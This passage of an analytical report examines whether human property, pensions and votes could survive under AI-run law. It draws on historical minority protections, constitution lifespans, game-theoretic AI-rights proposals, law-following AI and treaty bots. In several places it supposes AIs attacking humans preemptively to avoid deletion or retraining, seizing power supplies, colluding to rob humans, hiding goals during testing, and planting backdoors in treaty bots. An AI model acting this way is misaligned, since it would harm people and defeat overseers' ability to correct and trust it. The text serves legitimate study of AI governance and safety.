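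British peers lost their veto over most legislation in 1911 but kept their land, subject to tax. Parliament introduced estate duty in 1894 with a top rate of 8 per cent, which had risen to 80 per cent by 1949. An estate inherited twice at that rate would shrink to 4 per cent of its original size. Many families sold land or demolished their houses, but others avoided much of the tax through early gifts and trusts. The writer Guy Shrubsole estimated in 2019 that the aristocracy and gentry still owned about 30 per cent of England. These families could afford excellent lawyers, unlike the retired woman with a house and a pension.

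The payments to India's princes are a closer match for her pension. Guive notes that some royal houses kept their lands throughout British rule. When the princes brought their states into independent India, they gave up power in return for tax-free annual payments, known as privy purses, which the 1950 constitution guaranteed. In 1970 a proposed amendment to end the payments failed in the upper house by less than one vote. The government then tried to end them by withdrawing its recognition of the princes, but the Supreme Court struck that down. Indira Gandhi won a large majority at the next election, and in December 1971 Parliament amended the constitution to end the payments, though most princes kept their palaces.

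Finland's Swedish speakers have kept their legal rights. They were about an eighth of the population in 1900 but dominated two of the four chambers of the old legislature. Universal suffrage ended that dominance in 1906. The 1919 constitution made Swedish a national language alongside Finnish, and the constitution that replaced it in 2000 kept the rule. Swedish speakers are now about 5 per cent of the population. They have their own political party, which larger parties have often wanted as a coalition partner, and it sat in every government from 1979 to 2015.

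### The cases side by side

| Who lost power | Protection | What they lost | Legal means | Time from guarantee to loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black voters in Louisiana | Fifteenth Amendment, 1870 | Nearly all their votes | Voter tests in a new state constitution | 28 years |
| Cherokee | Treaty, 1791 | Their eastern land | New treaty signed by a minority | 44 years |
| Kiowa, Comanche and Plains Apache | Treaty requiring consent of three-quarters, 1867 | About 2 million acres | Ordinary statute | 33 years |
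| White Zimbabweans | 20 reserved seats, 1980 | The seats | Amendment | 7 years |
| White Zimbabwean farmers | Adequate compensation, 1980 | Court review of payments, then the land | Three amendments | 10 to 25 years |
| White South Africans | Just and equitable compensation, 1996 | Certainty of some payment | Ordinary statute, after a failed amendment | 28 years |
| Indian princes | Annual payments, 1950 | The payments | Amendment | 22 years |
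| German nobles | Property rights, 1919 | Large eastern estates | Decrees under Soviet occupation | 26 years |
| British peers | Ordinary property law | Much of their wealth | Estate duty | Gradual, from 1894 |
| Swedish speakers in Finland | Language rights, 1919 | Neither language right nor status | None | Still in force |

Most of the losses came between 20 and 45 years after the guarantee. By then, many of the politicians who had made it were dead or retired, and their successors felt less bound by it. The sample is too small to prove that this caused the losses. But if a protection lasts about thirty years, someone who retires in its twentieth year would lose it about ten years into retirement.

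Groups that lost their protections usually lost them without a formal repeal. The Fifteenth Amendment never changed, and Congress did not ask the Kiowa to give up their three-quarters rule. Where protections held, the majority was usually divided or needed the minority for something. South Africa's land reformers disagreed with each other, and Finnish parties needed coalition partners.

### Which written rights change what governments do

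Adam Chilton and Mila Versteeg tested across many countries whether constitutional rights make a difference. According to Linos, in *Organizational Rights in Times of Crisis*, they compared countries that had a given right with countries that did not, and compared the same countries before and after they adopted it. In *Our Theory on How Rights Matter in a Nutshell*, Chilton and Versteeg report that freedom of religion and the rights to form unions and political parties were associated with better outcomes, but that a ban on torture and the rights to free speech, free movement, education and health care were not.

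Their explanation is that people exercise these three rights through organisations. When a government attacks a union, the union already has members, money and a reason to resist. It can tell its members that the government has crossed a line, and assure each of them that others will turn up to protest. A tortured prisoner has no such organisation. Chilton and Versteeg had already proposed this distinction in *Do Constitutional Rights Make a Difference?* (2016), and they think it holds in dictatorships as well as democracies.

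These findings are correlations, and countries that adopt union rights may already have strong unions. Linos also questioned how much a vague clause can help people agree that a government has broken it. But she thought early evidence from the Covid-19 pandemic fitted the theory, because governments seemed to restrict religion and unions somewhat less than movement and schooling.

Black southerners' experience also supports the idea that organizations help a group defend its rights. They lost the vote but largely kept their churches, which later housed meetings and raised money for the civil rights movement. In Zimbabwe, the farmers had a well-run union and still lost their land. This fits Chilton and Versteeg's comparison of constitutional rights to speed bumps, which slow a determined government without stopping it.

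This suggests that a clause protecting pensioners' associations might help the retired owner more than another clause protecting pensions. AARP, the American association for older people, has tens of millions of members, partly because it offers them discounts and insurance as well as lobbying. However, an organisation's influence comes from what its members can do together, and AIs that did not need human votes or labour could ignore even a very large one.

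### How long constitutions last

In *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (2007), Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton traced every national constitution they could identify from 1789 to 2006. They counted a change as an amendment if politicians followed the existing constitution's amendment procedure, and otherwise as a replacement. Of 792 constitutions, 518 had been replaced and 82 suspended, leaving 192 in force. The mean lifespan was 17 years. Half had ended by age 18, and an estimated 19 per cent would reach 50.

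According to a summary of the later book by Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, the median lifespan of a constitution is 19 years, in line with Albert's worldwide average. Albert's figure of 43 years for democracies matches the mean that the legal scholar Brian Christopher Jones calculated in November 2025 for Western Europe and North America. The mean for Latin America and the Caribbean was 15 years.

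Elkins and colleagues attribute the replacement of constitutions mainly to ambitious leaders, who are most tempted to break constitutional limits during a crisis. Brazil's 1934 constitution would have barred President Getúlio Vargas from re-election in 1938, so in 1937 he declared it void and issued another. A coup roughly doubled the risk that a constitution would be replaced, and defeat in war raised it by about half.

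They also found that a constitution that was easy to amend had a 70 per cent chance of lasting 50 years, compared with 13 per cent for one that was hard to amend. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to protect humans through entrenchment, because leaders who cannot change a constitution may discard it. But an easily amended constitution can survive while the rights in it disappear. A sensible compromise would be to entrench a short list of human protections and make everything else easy to change, so that AIs would have fewer reasons to replace the whole document.

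Governments now seem to prefer amending constitutions to replacing them. *A Year in Constitution-Building* (Oancea, 2026) reports that only Guinea adopted a new constitution in 2025, and that most of the amendments adopted that year came from anti-democratic leaders. Cambodia, for example, removed its constitutional ban on revoking citizenship and left the matter to ordinary law, so legislators can now change who has citizens' rights without changing the rights themselves.

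### Political change at ten times the speed

Bostrom and Shulman think people would need "ultra-stable peace and socioeconomic protections" to be secure against upheavals that happen at digital speed. The data on constitutions roughly indicate how stable those protections would have to be to last 50 years.

Suppose a constitution faces the same risk of replacement every year and has a chance S of lasting 50 years. If political change became ten times faster, those 50 years would contain as much change as 500 ordinary years, and the chance would become S¹⁰. The result depends on which replacement rate we take from the data.

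| Yearly risk of replacement | Basis | Chance of lasting 50 years | Same 50 years, ten times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6% | Half last 19 years | 16% | 1 in 80 million |
| 3.3% | 19% reach age 50 | 19% | 1 in 16 million |
| 2.3% | Western mean of 43 years | 31% | 1 in 110,000 |
| 2% | Published rate at age 50 | 36% | 1 in 24,000 |
| 0.5% | Illustrative, for a very stable country | 78% | 8% |

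The 2 per cent rate comes from I-CONnect's *Are Constitutions like Marriage?* (2009), which quotes the later book. It also gives a peak rate of 2.7 per cent, at age fifteen. The published figures are slightly inconsistent, because if the risk never rose above 2.7 per cent, half of all constitutions would last more than 25 years. This doesn't change the conclusion that even a country seven times as stable as the world average would probably replace its constitution within 50 years if politics moved ten times faster.

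A right can survive the replacement of a constitution, as it did for Finland's Swedish speakers in 2000. Elkins and colleagues compared constitutions on 92 features and found that new ones moderately resembled those they replaced, with a correlation of 0.53, while amended ones had a correlation of 0.98 with their earlier versions. Nearly all new constitutions protect property in some form.

Suppose the retired owner's right to compensation has a 90 per cent chance of surviving each replacement of the constitution. At the Western rate, a country averages about 1.2 replacements in 50 years, so her right has an 89 per cent chance of lasting that long. If constitutions were replaced ten times as often, there would be about 12 replacements and her chance would fall to 31 per cent. It would return to 89 per cent only if each new constitution had a 99 per cent chance of keeping the right. If each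 of the 12 had only a 50 per cent chance of keeping it, the right would almost certainly be gone after 50 years.

The calculation also leaves out rights that people lose while the constitution stays in force, as Giles and Lone Wolf did under the US Constitution.

The assumption that politics would speed up tenfold is much less certain than the arithmetic. Elections follow the calendar, and armies and power stations take time to build, however fast digital minds think. Some causes of upheaval, such as a president's wish for another term, might disappear. Bostrom and Shulman's warning applies only if AIs have as many wars and revolutions per subjective year as humans have had.

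### How closely humans would resemble these groups

Humans would be in a weaker position than past groups that lost power in several ways. In Montgomery in 1955 and 1956, Black residents refused to ride the city's buses for more than a year, and the bus company suffered because they had been most of its passengers. White Zimbabweans obtained the Lancaster House terms only because they could fight. About six million Black Americans left the South between 1910 and 1970, many for northern cities where they could vote, and politicians in Washington came to need those votes. If people lost power to AIs everywhere, they would have nowhere to emigrate to, and there would be no outside government to send officials to register them to vote.

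These groups also usually lost political power while they still had economic value. Humans might lose economic value first and then try to keep political power. A reader replying to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's post on AIs and existing law wrote that examples of groups keeping power this way seem rare or nonexistent. Pensioners, who no longer work but still vote, are only a partial exception because today's workers expect to become pensioners themselves.

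Humans might be safer in other ways. Black Zimbabweans and South Africans had strong grievances because colonial governments had taken their land, and a 1913 law had confined Black South Africans, most of the population, to about 7 per cent of the country. AIs might have no such history with humans, unless people had spent years creating emulations like Emma and treating them as property.

AIs might also want less of what the retired owner has. Georgia's settlers wanted Cherokee land in particular, which was limited. Social Security costs about 5 per cent of US economic output. If AIs made the economy a hundred times larger, the same payments would cost about 0.05 per cent. But humans as a whole would start out owning almost everything, as white farmers owned much of Zimbabwe's best land, so AIs would gain much more by taking humans' property than by taking one woman's pension.

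India's Parliament abolished its payments to the former princes even though the payments were a tiny share of the national budget. Its members did so largely because they thought it wrong for a republic to pay people for having once ruled. AIs could come to think the same about paying humans.

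## Would AIs have their own reasons to respect human rights?

India's legislators ended the princes' payments without making other Indians afraid for their savings. Some writers argue that AIs could not take humans' property without making other owners afraid for theirs, so AIs with property of their own would protect human property out of self-interest, even if they cared nothing for people. If so, AIs that controlled the law would have a reason not to change it. Hanson's 2009 proposal needed them to have such a reason.

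### Why nobody robs Alaska

Guive Assadi asks why the other 49 states don't rob Alaska, which is worth roughly $1 trillion excluding federal property. Forty-nine states are more than enough to ratify an amendment stripping Alaskans of every right, and they would easily win a war. Assadi accepts that other Americans care about Alaskans, but thinks fear matters more. If the states robbed Alaska, people elsewhere would fear being robbed next. They would stop building things they expected to lose, so even the robbers would soon find less to buy. Assadi thinks that removing the Cherokee likewise harmed the United States.

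On this view, secure property is a focal point, an arrangement that people keep to because each expects the others to, whether or not they like one another. According to Assadi, it isn't a human instinct, since hunter-gatherers shared their kills and sometimes murdered a skilled hunter who refused to. Large economies protect property because they work badly without it, and an economy of AIs might need to protect it too.

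Assadi would therefore let AIs earn wages, own things and make contracts once they have goals that persist from one task to the next. He thinks today's AIs lack such goals. With these rights, an AI that wanted only paperclips could work, invest and buy paperclips, and it would have savings that it could lose in a revolution.

Assadi's main historical evidence is Russia after 1917, where the Bolsheviks confiscated most land and factories. In episode 48 of the podcast AXRP, he tells Daniel Filan that industrial output fell by 80 per cent and the grain harvest by 40 per cent. A civil war caused some of the decline. The Bolsheviks also took property from the people who ran the farms and factories, and taking it from people who no longer ran anything might do much less damage.

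Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to the leading AI companies and so benefits if they keep building more capable AIs. That is a reason to check the steps of his argument rather than rely on his confidence in it, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

### A game between humans and AIs

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), by the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, makes a similar proposal but argues for it differently. It starts from the fact that a company owns its AI and may delete or retrain it. If the AI shares 40 per cent of the company's goals, the company will want to replace it with one that shares 80 per cent. An AI that foresees this has a reason to attack first, and because the police and the government would side with the company, it has a reason to attack everyone. Threatening to punish the AI does little to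 deter it, since it already expects to be deleted.

Salib and Goldstein model this as a two-player game between humans and AIs. "Attack" means trying to permanently disable the other side, which for humans includes shutting the AIs down or retraining them.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| AIs leave humans alone | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

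If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If humans hold back, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Attacking is better for the AIs in both cases, and the same reasoning applies to humans. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have got 3,000 each if both had held back. This is an equilibrium, because neither side can do better by changing only its own choice.

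Humans and AIs can't avoid war by signing a contract not to attack each other, because the winner of a war would leave no court to enforce it. Giving AIs a right not to be deleted would not reliably help either. Humans would have to give something up whenever they honoured that right, so the AIs would doubt that humans would keep honouring it.

Ordinary trade is different because both sides gain. An AI might design a vaccine in return for some computing power, and a court can enforce a deal of that size. In Salib and Goldstein's model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 trades each has earned 5,001, slightly more than it could have gained by attacking. They would therefore give AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue those who injure them.

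Salib and Goldstein's calculation depends on fixing an attacker's total at 5,000, however much it has already earned from trade. A real AI would keep its past earnings, so it would compare the 5,000 with what it expected to earn from future trades. For trading to remain the better choice, it would have to expect about 1,667 more trades every time it considered attacking. If each trade had more than a 0.06 per cent chance of being the last, it would expect fewer, and attacking would gain it more.

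A known end date would undermine peaceful trade between humans and AIs. If both sides knew which trade would be the last, each would do better to attack than to make that trade. Expecting this, each would want to attack one trade earlier, and so on back to the first trade. Salib and Goldstein accept that their result requires trade to have no fixed end.

Trust matters too, because even when trade is worth more, each side still does best to attack if it expects the other to. If a peaceful future is worth 10,000 to an AI, it should trade if it thinks there is more than a one in six chance that humans will also trade. If peace is worth only 6,000, it needs a better than even chance. Salib and Goldstein suggest granting the rights early, before AIs are dangerous, because if humans gave up some control while they could still keep it, that would show they meant to trade.

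They also cite evidence that trade reduces violence between people. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today, and Israelis who were given Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. But in these cases each side could expect the other to remain useful.

### What if human work is worth nothing?

Salib and Goldstein say that their scheme fails in the long run if humans have nothing to sell. AIs could buy land and computers from humans for a while, but once the AIs had bought what they wanted, humans would need to work.

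On one view, human work could stay valuable even if AIs did every job better. Suppose a lawyer who bills 1,000 dollars an hour can do her own taxes in half an hour. That would cost her 500 dollars in lost fees, so she pays a slower accountant 300 dollars to do them. Similarly, an AI that wanted to use every available chip to search for prime numbers might pay a human to maintain its servers rather than divert chips from the search.

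Whether an AI would have its own reasons to respect human rights depends on which resource is scarce. An AI short of chips could gain by hiring people, since they don't need chips to live. But people do need energy, and if that were scarce, Salib and Goldstein expect that the AI would seize the power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

Even when an AI is willing to hire people, it doesn't have to pay them enough to live on. If a robot could maintain the servers for 2 dollars a day, including the cost of its chips, no AI would pay a human more than that for the same work. The retired owner doesn't work, so she would be safe only if robbing her would alarm the people whose work the AIs wanted.

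Assadi does not assume that human labour is valuable. He argues that even if humans only lived off what they own, AIs would leave them alone because robbing them would frighten other AIs. His argument therefore requires many AIs, while Salib and Goldstein's treats all AIs as a single player and could work with just one. If there were only one AI and human work were worthless, neither argument would give it a reason to respect human rights.

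Both proposals also need companies to build AIs whose earnings they don't own. In AXRP's *44* (2025), Filan and Salib discussed whether this could be profitable, and Assadi remembers Filan asking whether the idea was secretly a proposal to pause AI. Assadi answered that companies could train AIs to hand over their wages willingly, or the law could give the creator a share. Filan objected that a company able to train an AI to give away its money could train it to do anything else, including to leave humans alone. Assadi replied that later generations of AIs might drift from their creators' values, and property rights would matter then.

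### The city run by mice

In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, Yudkowsky and Soares answer plans of this kind by imagining a city legally run by mice, which make decisions by running over a board with the options written on it. They don't try to predict when or how this arrangement would end, only that it could not last, because capable residents would be taking orders from animals that could do almost nothing.

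They also deny that robbing humans would set a precedent. When a farmer takes eggs from a hen, his neighbours don't worry that he will steal theirs. Similarly, AIs could take human property and still respect one another's.

One reply is that humans, unlike mice and hens, can make an offer or go to court. Assadi illustrates this with an example about ants that he credits to the researcher Katja Grace. People would gladly pay ants to clean the insides of pipes if they could explain the job and the wage to them. Humans can talk to AIs and sign contracts with them. Assadi adds that Amazon doesn't take the cart of a man selling ice cream on a beach, even though he may never understand how Amazon is organised.

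If Amazon took an ice cream seller's cart, it would have to deal with the police. If AIs were also the police, the seller's only protection would be the AIs' fear of setting a precedent.

Filan asked Assadi whether that fear changes anyone's behaviour. Many animals seem to understand not wanting to be killed, yet people kill pigs without worrying that they are setting an example for AIs. Assadi answered that pigs don't themselves respect a rule against killing, and that most people have never thought about how AIs might treat them. Filan's impression was that even most people who work on the risks of AI are not vegetarians. That is casual evidence, but it suggests that the fear of being next is a weak motive when the threat is distant.

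Humans living under AI-made law could be compared to a baby who inherits a fortune. The baby can't understand or defend the money, but trustees manage it, and courts punish trustees who steal. So an owner with no power can be safe if powerful people enforce the rules against one another. But those people were once children themselves, and most people love children. AIs would need some other reason to act as honest trustees for humans.

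### Those who produce nothing

Filan's main objection to the Alaska example is that Alaskans work. If humans produced nothing, AIs could adopt the rule that only those who do useful work keep their property, and no working AI would have to worry about losing its own. Alaskans would also fight back, and other Americans can easily imagine being in their place.

Assadi replies that every working AI expects newer models to make it obsolete, after which it will have to live on its savings, as humans would. An AI that helps establish that the strong may rob those who are no longer useful could then be robbed itself. Filan thought it plausible that AI progress would continue long enough for this to matter.

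The more humans owned, the stronger this fear would have to be to protect them. Suppose the AIs could divide all human property among themselves, but doing so would make each AI more likely to lose everything once it became obsolete. If they care only about their expected wealth, they gain by taking the property unless the added risk is larger than the human share of all wealth. If humans own 1 per cent, an added risk of 2 per cent is enough to deter the AIs. If humans own 90 per cent, taking it makes the AIs ten times richer, and even an added risk of 80 per cent would not deter them.

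Alaska is at the safe end of this range, since 1 trillion dollars is less than 1 per cent of American wealth. Assadi expects AIs to earn most of the world's property gradually through work and investment, which would make robbing humans less tempting every year. But humans would be in the most danger early on, when they still owned nearly everything and AIs had only just become strong enough to take it.

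Some AIs might never expect to become obsolete. Assadi thinks they would still have to consider the weaker AIs they relied on, which might strike or demand higher wages after seeing humans robbed. Filan imagined top AIs making up 60 per cent of the workforce and weaker ones 40 per cent. Suppose each group produces in proportion to its numbers, and seizing human property would bring the top AIs 10 per cent of the economy's income. If the weaker AIs then cut their work by a third, the economy would lose about 13 per cent of its income, and the top AIs would end up worse off if they bore that loss. If the weaker AIs cut their work by only a tenth, the loss would be 4 per cent and the top AIs would still gain. Filan also pointed out that the top AIs could replace the strikers with copies of themselves.

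The comparison with human retirement is also weak because an AI might not care about its own survival. A retired woman needs her savings because she wants to go on living. An old AI that wanted only paperclips could give everything it owned to a newer model with the same goal and lose nothing by being switched off. Only AIs that cared about their own survival or could not find a successor they trusted would fear becoming obsolete.

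AIs might also avoid obsolescence through upgrades. Assadi asks why humans couldn't be upgraded too. Filan answers, more convincingly, that engineers can design an AI to be easy to upgrade, whereas the brain did not evolve to be.

### One AI or many?

Assadi accepts that a single AI that needed nobody else would have no reason to worry about precedent. Yudkowsky and Soares think one AI might pull ahead of its rivals, or several might jointly build a successor to pursue their combined goals, but they say the outcome is hard to predict.

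The evidence in 2026 favours many AIs rather than a single dominant one, at least for now. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all sell models of broadly similar ability. But each company runs enormous numbers of copies of its models, and copies with the same goals may not need to fear one another. Yudkowsky and Soares count all instances working towards the same end as one AI. Salib and Goldstein likewise think that the first AI to outperform people at most valuable work might act as a single decision-maker, even with millions of copies.

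The number of different goals therefore matters more than the number of AIs. If five families of models did nearly all the work, and the models in each family shared the same goals, an agreement to rob humans might need only five parties.

### Gradual or sudden advance?

Assadi's argument works best if AIs spend many years working alongside people under the same laws, because the AIs would then accumulate property and contracts that depended on those laws. If AIs overtook everyone within a few months, they would have little invested in the existing system.

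Much depends on what happens when AIs do AI research. Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth use r for the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency when cumulative research effort doubles. Suppose AIs do all the research on a fixed stock of chips and work proportionally faster as their software becomes more efficient. If r is 1.5, each doubling of cumulative effort takes about 29 per cent less time than the one before, and progress explodes. If r is 0.7, each takes about 23 per cent longer, and progress slows.

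Nobody knows the value of r, but Assadi thinks the noisy estimates give about an even chance that it has recently been above 1. He puts the chance of an explosion lower, at 5 to 10 per cent, because past progress also relied on more chips and data, and AIs would have to manage without new supplies of either. The reason is sensible, but the size of the adjustment is his own judgement.

He also expects a long period of cooperation because AIs' abilities are so uneven. Early in 2026 he observed that AIs could beat most professional programmers in competitions but were not ready to replace junior developers. That gap has narrowed quickly, since AIs now write most of the code at the leading AI companies and do a growing share of their research. Neither fact shows that r is above 1, but both make it risky to count on decades of overlap.

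Even if AIs receive property rights, Assadi puts the chance of a disaster such as human extinction or enslavement at roughly 5 to 10 per cent, mostly because of a possible sudden leap. He thinks the chance might be twice as high without those rights.

### Can AIs check one another?

If AIs can judge one another only by past behaviour, an AI that has robbed humans might look dangerous to other AIs. If they can inspect one another's inner workings, however, an AI could confirm that another was willing to rob humans but would never rob AIs, and respect for human property would be useless as a test of character.

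Yudkowsky and Soares expect AIs to find ways of checking each other, perhaps by inspecting one another's minds or redesigning themselves to be easier to read. Assadi is more doubtful, because neural networks are opaque even to themselves. He discusses treaty bots, which are AIs that the parties to an agreement build together to enforce it, but notes that one party might secretly include a back door.

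Today's evidence supports Assadi's view. Researchers can study a model's internal workings far more easily than a living brain, but they can't yet confirm that a model will keep a promise. Salib and Goldstein cite experiments in which models hid their real goals during testing. But AIs more capable than human researchers would have strong reasons to find a way to confirm each other's promises, because reliable promises would help them in all their other dealings. Exact copies might not need one, since each could predict what the other would do by asking what it would do itself.

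### Is "human" an easy line to draw?

A precedent is frightening only if nobody can tell where it will stop. Assadi points out that most divisions between groups never lead to war, and he expects alliances that mix humans and AIs. He thinks denying AIs rights would make a division between humans and AIs more likely, because AIs would then share a grievance. Slave revolts, for example, have sometimes led to massacres of free people, including those who owned no slaves.

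The law already distinguishes humans from AIs. Four American states ban AI personhood, and courts have little trouble telling a human from a computer program. Emulations like Emma and people with implants might one day blur the boundary, but nearly everyone alive now is clearly human.

This is the weakest part of Assadi's case. Even if AIs were numerous, advanced gradually and couldn't read one another's minds, they could all still understand that a law against human owners would never apply to them. Some of the best safeguards for humans, such as a veto or legislative chamber reserved for them, make this worse. They need a precise definition of "human", which AIs could also use to identify whom they could rob without endangering themselves.

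Human pensions might be safer if they were in the same investment funds as AI savings. If a government took the pensions, AIs would see it taking money from accounts much like their own. A statute could still cancel only the human accounts, since fund managers would know which they were. But more AIs would have reason to watch what the government did, and the fund managers would have reason to object.

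### Which rights would be safe?

If Assadi is right about all four points, the retired owner could be fairly confident that no AI government would simply confiscate her house. She might be safer still if she owned shares in companies that AIs also owned, because an attack on those shares would threaten AI investors directly.

The owner's vote would be much less secure, because AIs could abolish human voting without touching anyone's property. Salib and Goldstein observe that foreign companies and immigrants who aren't citizens often keep secure contracts and property even where they can't vote, because governments that taxed them too heavily would lose the benefits of trading with them. AIs could treat humans the same way. That might be tolerable for someone with valuable work to offer, but the owner has no such work.

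AIs might share some human interests in liberty but not others. If they feared arbitrary deletion, they might want a general rule against punishing anyone without a trial, and humans could benefit from it. They would have no similar interest in letting people hold meetings or walk around at night. Because AIs don't breathe, they could also support a law permitting more air pollution without worrying about their own health.

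The pension has the least protection, because she doesn't own it. Assadi suggested that AIs might want to retire, and could then favour a scheme that covered everyone. But he didn't want to rest the argument on that, and AIs could provide for their own retirement without including humans.

Even her house would be vulnerable to taxation. A tax of 3 per cent a year on its 300,000-dollar value would take 9,000 dollars of her 24,000-dollar pension. An AI-run company earning 15 per cent on its assets could pay the same rate and still grow by 12 per cent a year. It would have no reason to fear being next, because it would already be paying the tax. Assadi's argument depends on a government not wanting to frighten other owners, and a predictable tax that they can all afford wouldn't frighten them.

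The threat of war would not protect humans from gradual losses. Salib and Goldstein imagine a war that destroys 20 per cent of all resources and that each side has an even chance of winning. Each side expects 40 per cent of the original resources from fighting, so both would prefer a settlement that gave them more. If AIs instead had a 95 per cent chance of winning and the war destroyed only 2 per cent, humans could expect 4.9 per cent from fighting and AIs 93.1 per cent. Both sides would then prefer any settlement that left humans with between 4.9 and 6.9 per cent. If humans owned half of everything, AIs could demand most of that half, and humans would do better to hand it over than to fight.

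When Filan asked about partial seizures, Assadi agreed that there would still be wars and revolutions and that some people would lose property. He mainly claims that AIs would not exterminate humans or take everything they had. But the poorer half of American households hold only about 2.5 per cent of the country's household wealth, so AIs could respect everyone's property rights and still leave many of these households unable to buy food once their wages and benefits stopped.

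## Can AIs be built to uphold human rights?

If AIs had no selfish reason to protect the retired owner, developers could still try to build AIs to protect her. They might build AIs that obey the law, an AI that enforces a treaty between humans and AIs, or a large population of AIs that want people to keep their rights. Each design would help her in some situations. But all of them require developers to choose at least some of what an AI wants, whereas Hanson hoped that law would keep people safe among AIs whose values they had not managed to choose.

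### AIs that refuse to break the law

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose AIs that work loyally for their users but refuse to break the law for them. They contrast these with "AI henchmen", which break the law whenever it helps their users and they expect to get away with it. If the data centre company wanted the owner's house, a henchman might forge her signature on a deed, while a law-following AI would refuse.

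Many earlier scholars imagined programming a few legal rules into a machine. O'Keefe and his co-authors instead expect AIs to read statutes and judgments in ordinary language, keep up with changes and consult lawyers in hard cases. They propose testing AIs before letting them exercise government power, because officials are often immune from lawsuits and a victim may get no compensation afterwards.

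They don't insist that an AI obey every law. They care most about the central parts of criminal and constitutional law, and about basic tort law, which makes people pay for the harm they cause. They care much less about jaywalking. A list of laws chosen this way would protect the owner's house fairly well, since it would cover forgery, violence and seizure without compensation. It might leave out the benefits statute that provides her pension.

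Developers must also decide which country's law an AI should follow. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* lists several possibilities, including the law of the place where the AI's servers, its developer or the people it affects are. The owner would want the AI to follow the law where she lives. If it followed the law where its servers are, a company could move them to a country that gave people fewer rights.

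The law would impose duties directly on these AIs without making them legal persons. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) describes this as the proposal's central innovation. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that several participants pointed out that an AI accused of breaking the law might need a lawyer and a right of appeal for the case to be fair. Imposing legal duties on AIs could therefore lead to giving them some of their first legal rights.

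### When the law is unclear

A law-following AI that is unsure what the law requires could reason about the law on its own or predict what a court would decide. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that an AI relying on its own reasoning might reach very unorthodox conclusions and act on them. They find prediction more appealing because it ties the AI's conclusions to the decisions of human judges.

The choice could have mattered to Jackson Giles, the Black voter whom Alabama refused to register. An AI registrar that interpreted the Fifteenth Amendment itself would probably have registered him. One that correctly predicted the Supreme Court's 1903 decision might have turned him away, because it would also have predicted that no court would order his registration.

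Predicting court rulings has other limits. Many of the rules that bind a government never reach a court, so an AI would have no ruling to predict. It would also have to ignore some things that affect rulings. O'Keefe and his co-authors say it must not count on bribing a judge, hiding evidence or obtaining a presidential pardon. They compare this with how US federal courts predict what a state's highest court would rule, without guessing which of its judges would take a bribe.

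If every law-following AI deferred to the courts, a single judge could quickly change the behaviour of millions of them. O'Keefe and his co-authors would reduce this danger by sending disputes about the law governing these AIs to panels of randomly chosen judges. That would work while the judges were human, but if AIs had replaced them, an AI police officer at the owner's door would be predicting how other AIs would rule on her rights.

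### When legislators repeal the right

Suppose an official tells a law-following AI to skip the owner's pension this month to save money. The AI refuses because the statute requires the payment. An AI majority then repeals the statute by the correct procedure, and the law-following AI stops paying her on the day the repeal takes effect. If an official asks it to send her one last payment out of pity, it refuses that too, because the government no longer has legal authority to spend the money.

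*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* lists as an advantage that the rules a law-following AI obeys change "automatically" as legislators enact, amend and repeal laws. This helps while humans control the legislature, because voters can correct a bad law and every AI will follow the correction. Once humans have lost that control, however, law-following AIs would efficiently carry out a repeal of human rights.

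AIs that followed the law might have protected people's land in some historical cases but not in others. In 1832, law-following officials in Georgia would have stopped giving away Cherokee land once the Supreme Court had ruled. In Zimbabwe, law-following police would have removed the people occupying white-owned farms when the courts ordered it, then evicted the farmers after the 2005 constitutional amendment. The Kiowa would have gained nothing, because the Supreme Court held that Congress could lawfully approve the sale of their land.

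Developers could close the gap by freezing the list of laws an AI must obey. *Law-Following AI 1*, O'Keefe's first informal version of the idea, required an AI to obey only "some defined set of human-originating rules". If that set were the law of 2026, the AI would keep paying the pension whatever later legislators did. But it would then disobey the law in force, on the authority of whoever had chosen the list. O'Keefe and his co-authors prefer law to a developer's own values mainly because elected legislators make it, and a frozen list would gradually lose that legitimacy.

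A better solution is to combine law-following AIs with a constitutional veto reserved for humans. If the constitution required human consent to end the pension, law-following AIs would treat a repeal without that consent as invalid and keep paying. The veto would no longer depend on human police to enforce it. People could still lose the pension if they agreed to end it.

### Treaty bots

A treaty bot would enforce an agreement that neither side could change alone. Bostrom and Shulman imagine developers making exact copies of an AI committed, perhaps permanently, to enforcing a treaty or a constitution. Suppose humans and AIs agree that nobody may take an occupied home from its human owner. The bot would monitor the land registry and control enough robots to stop a demolition crew. If an AI legislature later abolished human property rights, the bot would keep enforcing the treaty.

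A treaty bot could also enforce promises too vague for an ordinary contract, such as a promise to keep the pension high enough for a comfortable life. Bostrom and Shulman think many treaty bots would need at least human-level abilities, partly because they would have to judge whether such promises had been kept.

Each side would need to know that the bot would not secretly favour the other. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that the two sides build it together and make its workings understandable to both. This fails if one side can hide a flaw that the other cannot find, which they call a "Trojan horse". For example, the bot might pass every test people thought to give it and protect homes for ten years, then stop.

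If human inspectors would catch 95 per cent of hidden flaws, an AI builder that hid one would probably be caught and lose the deal, so it might not try. If they would catch only 5 per cent, it could expect to succeed. As AIs became more capable, human inspections would become less effective and people would need the treaty more.

Humans could instead design the bot, and the more capable AIs could inspect it. Humans would then not have to search for flaws hidden by a cleverer builder. But they would have to design something strong enough to restrain AIs more capable than themselves, and they may not be able to. The AIs might also notice an accidental weakness in the design and sign the treaty without disclosing it.

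People could ask other AIs to inspect the treaty bot. If several AIs from different developers examined it separately and all approved, that would be some reassurance, but very little if the inspectors shared an interest in weakening the treaty. To rule that out, people would already need at least one capable AI they could trust, and if they had one, they would have less need of a treaty bot.

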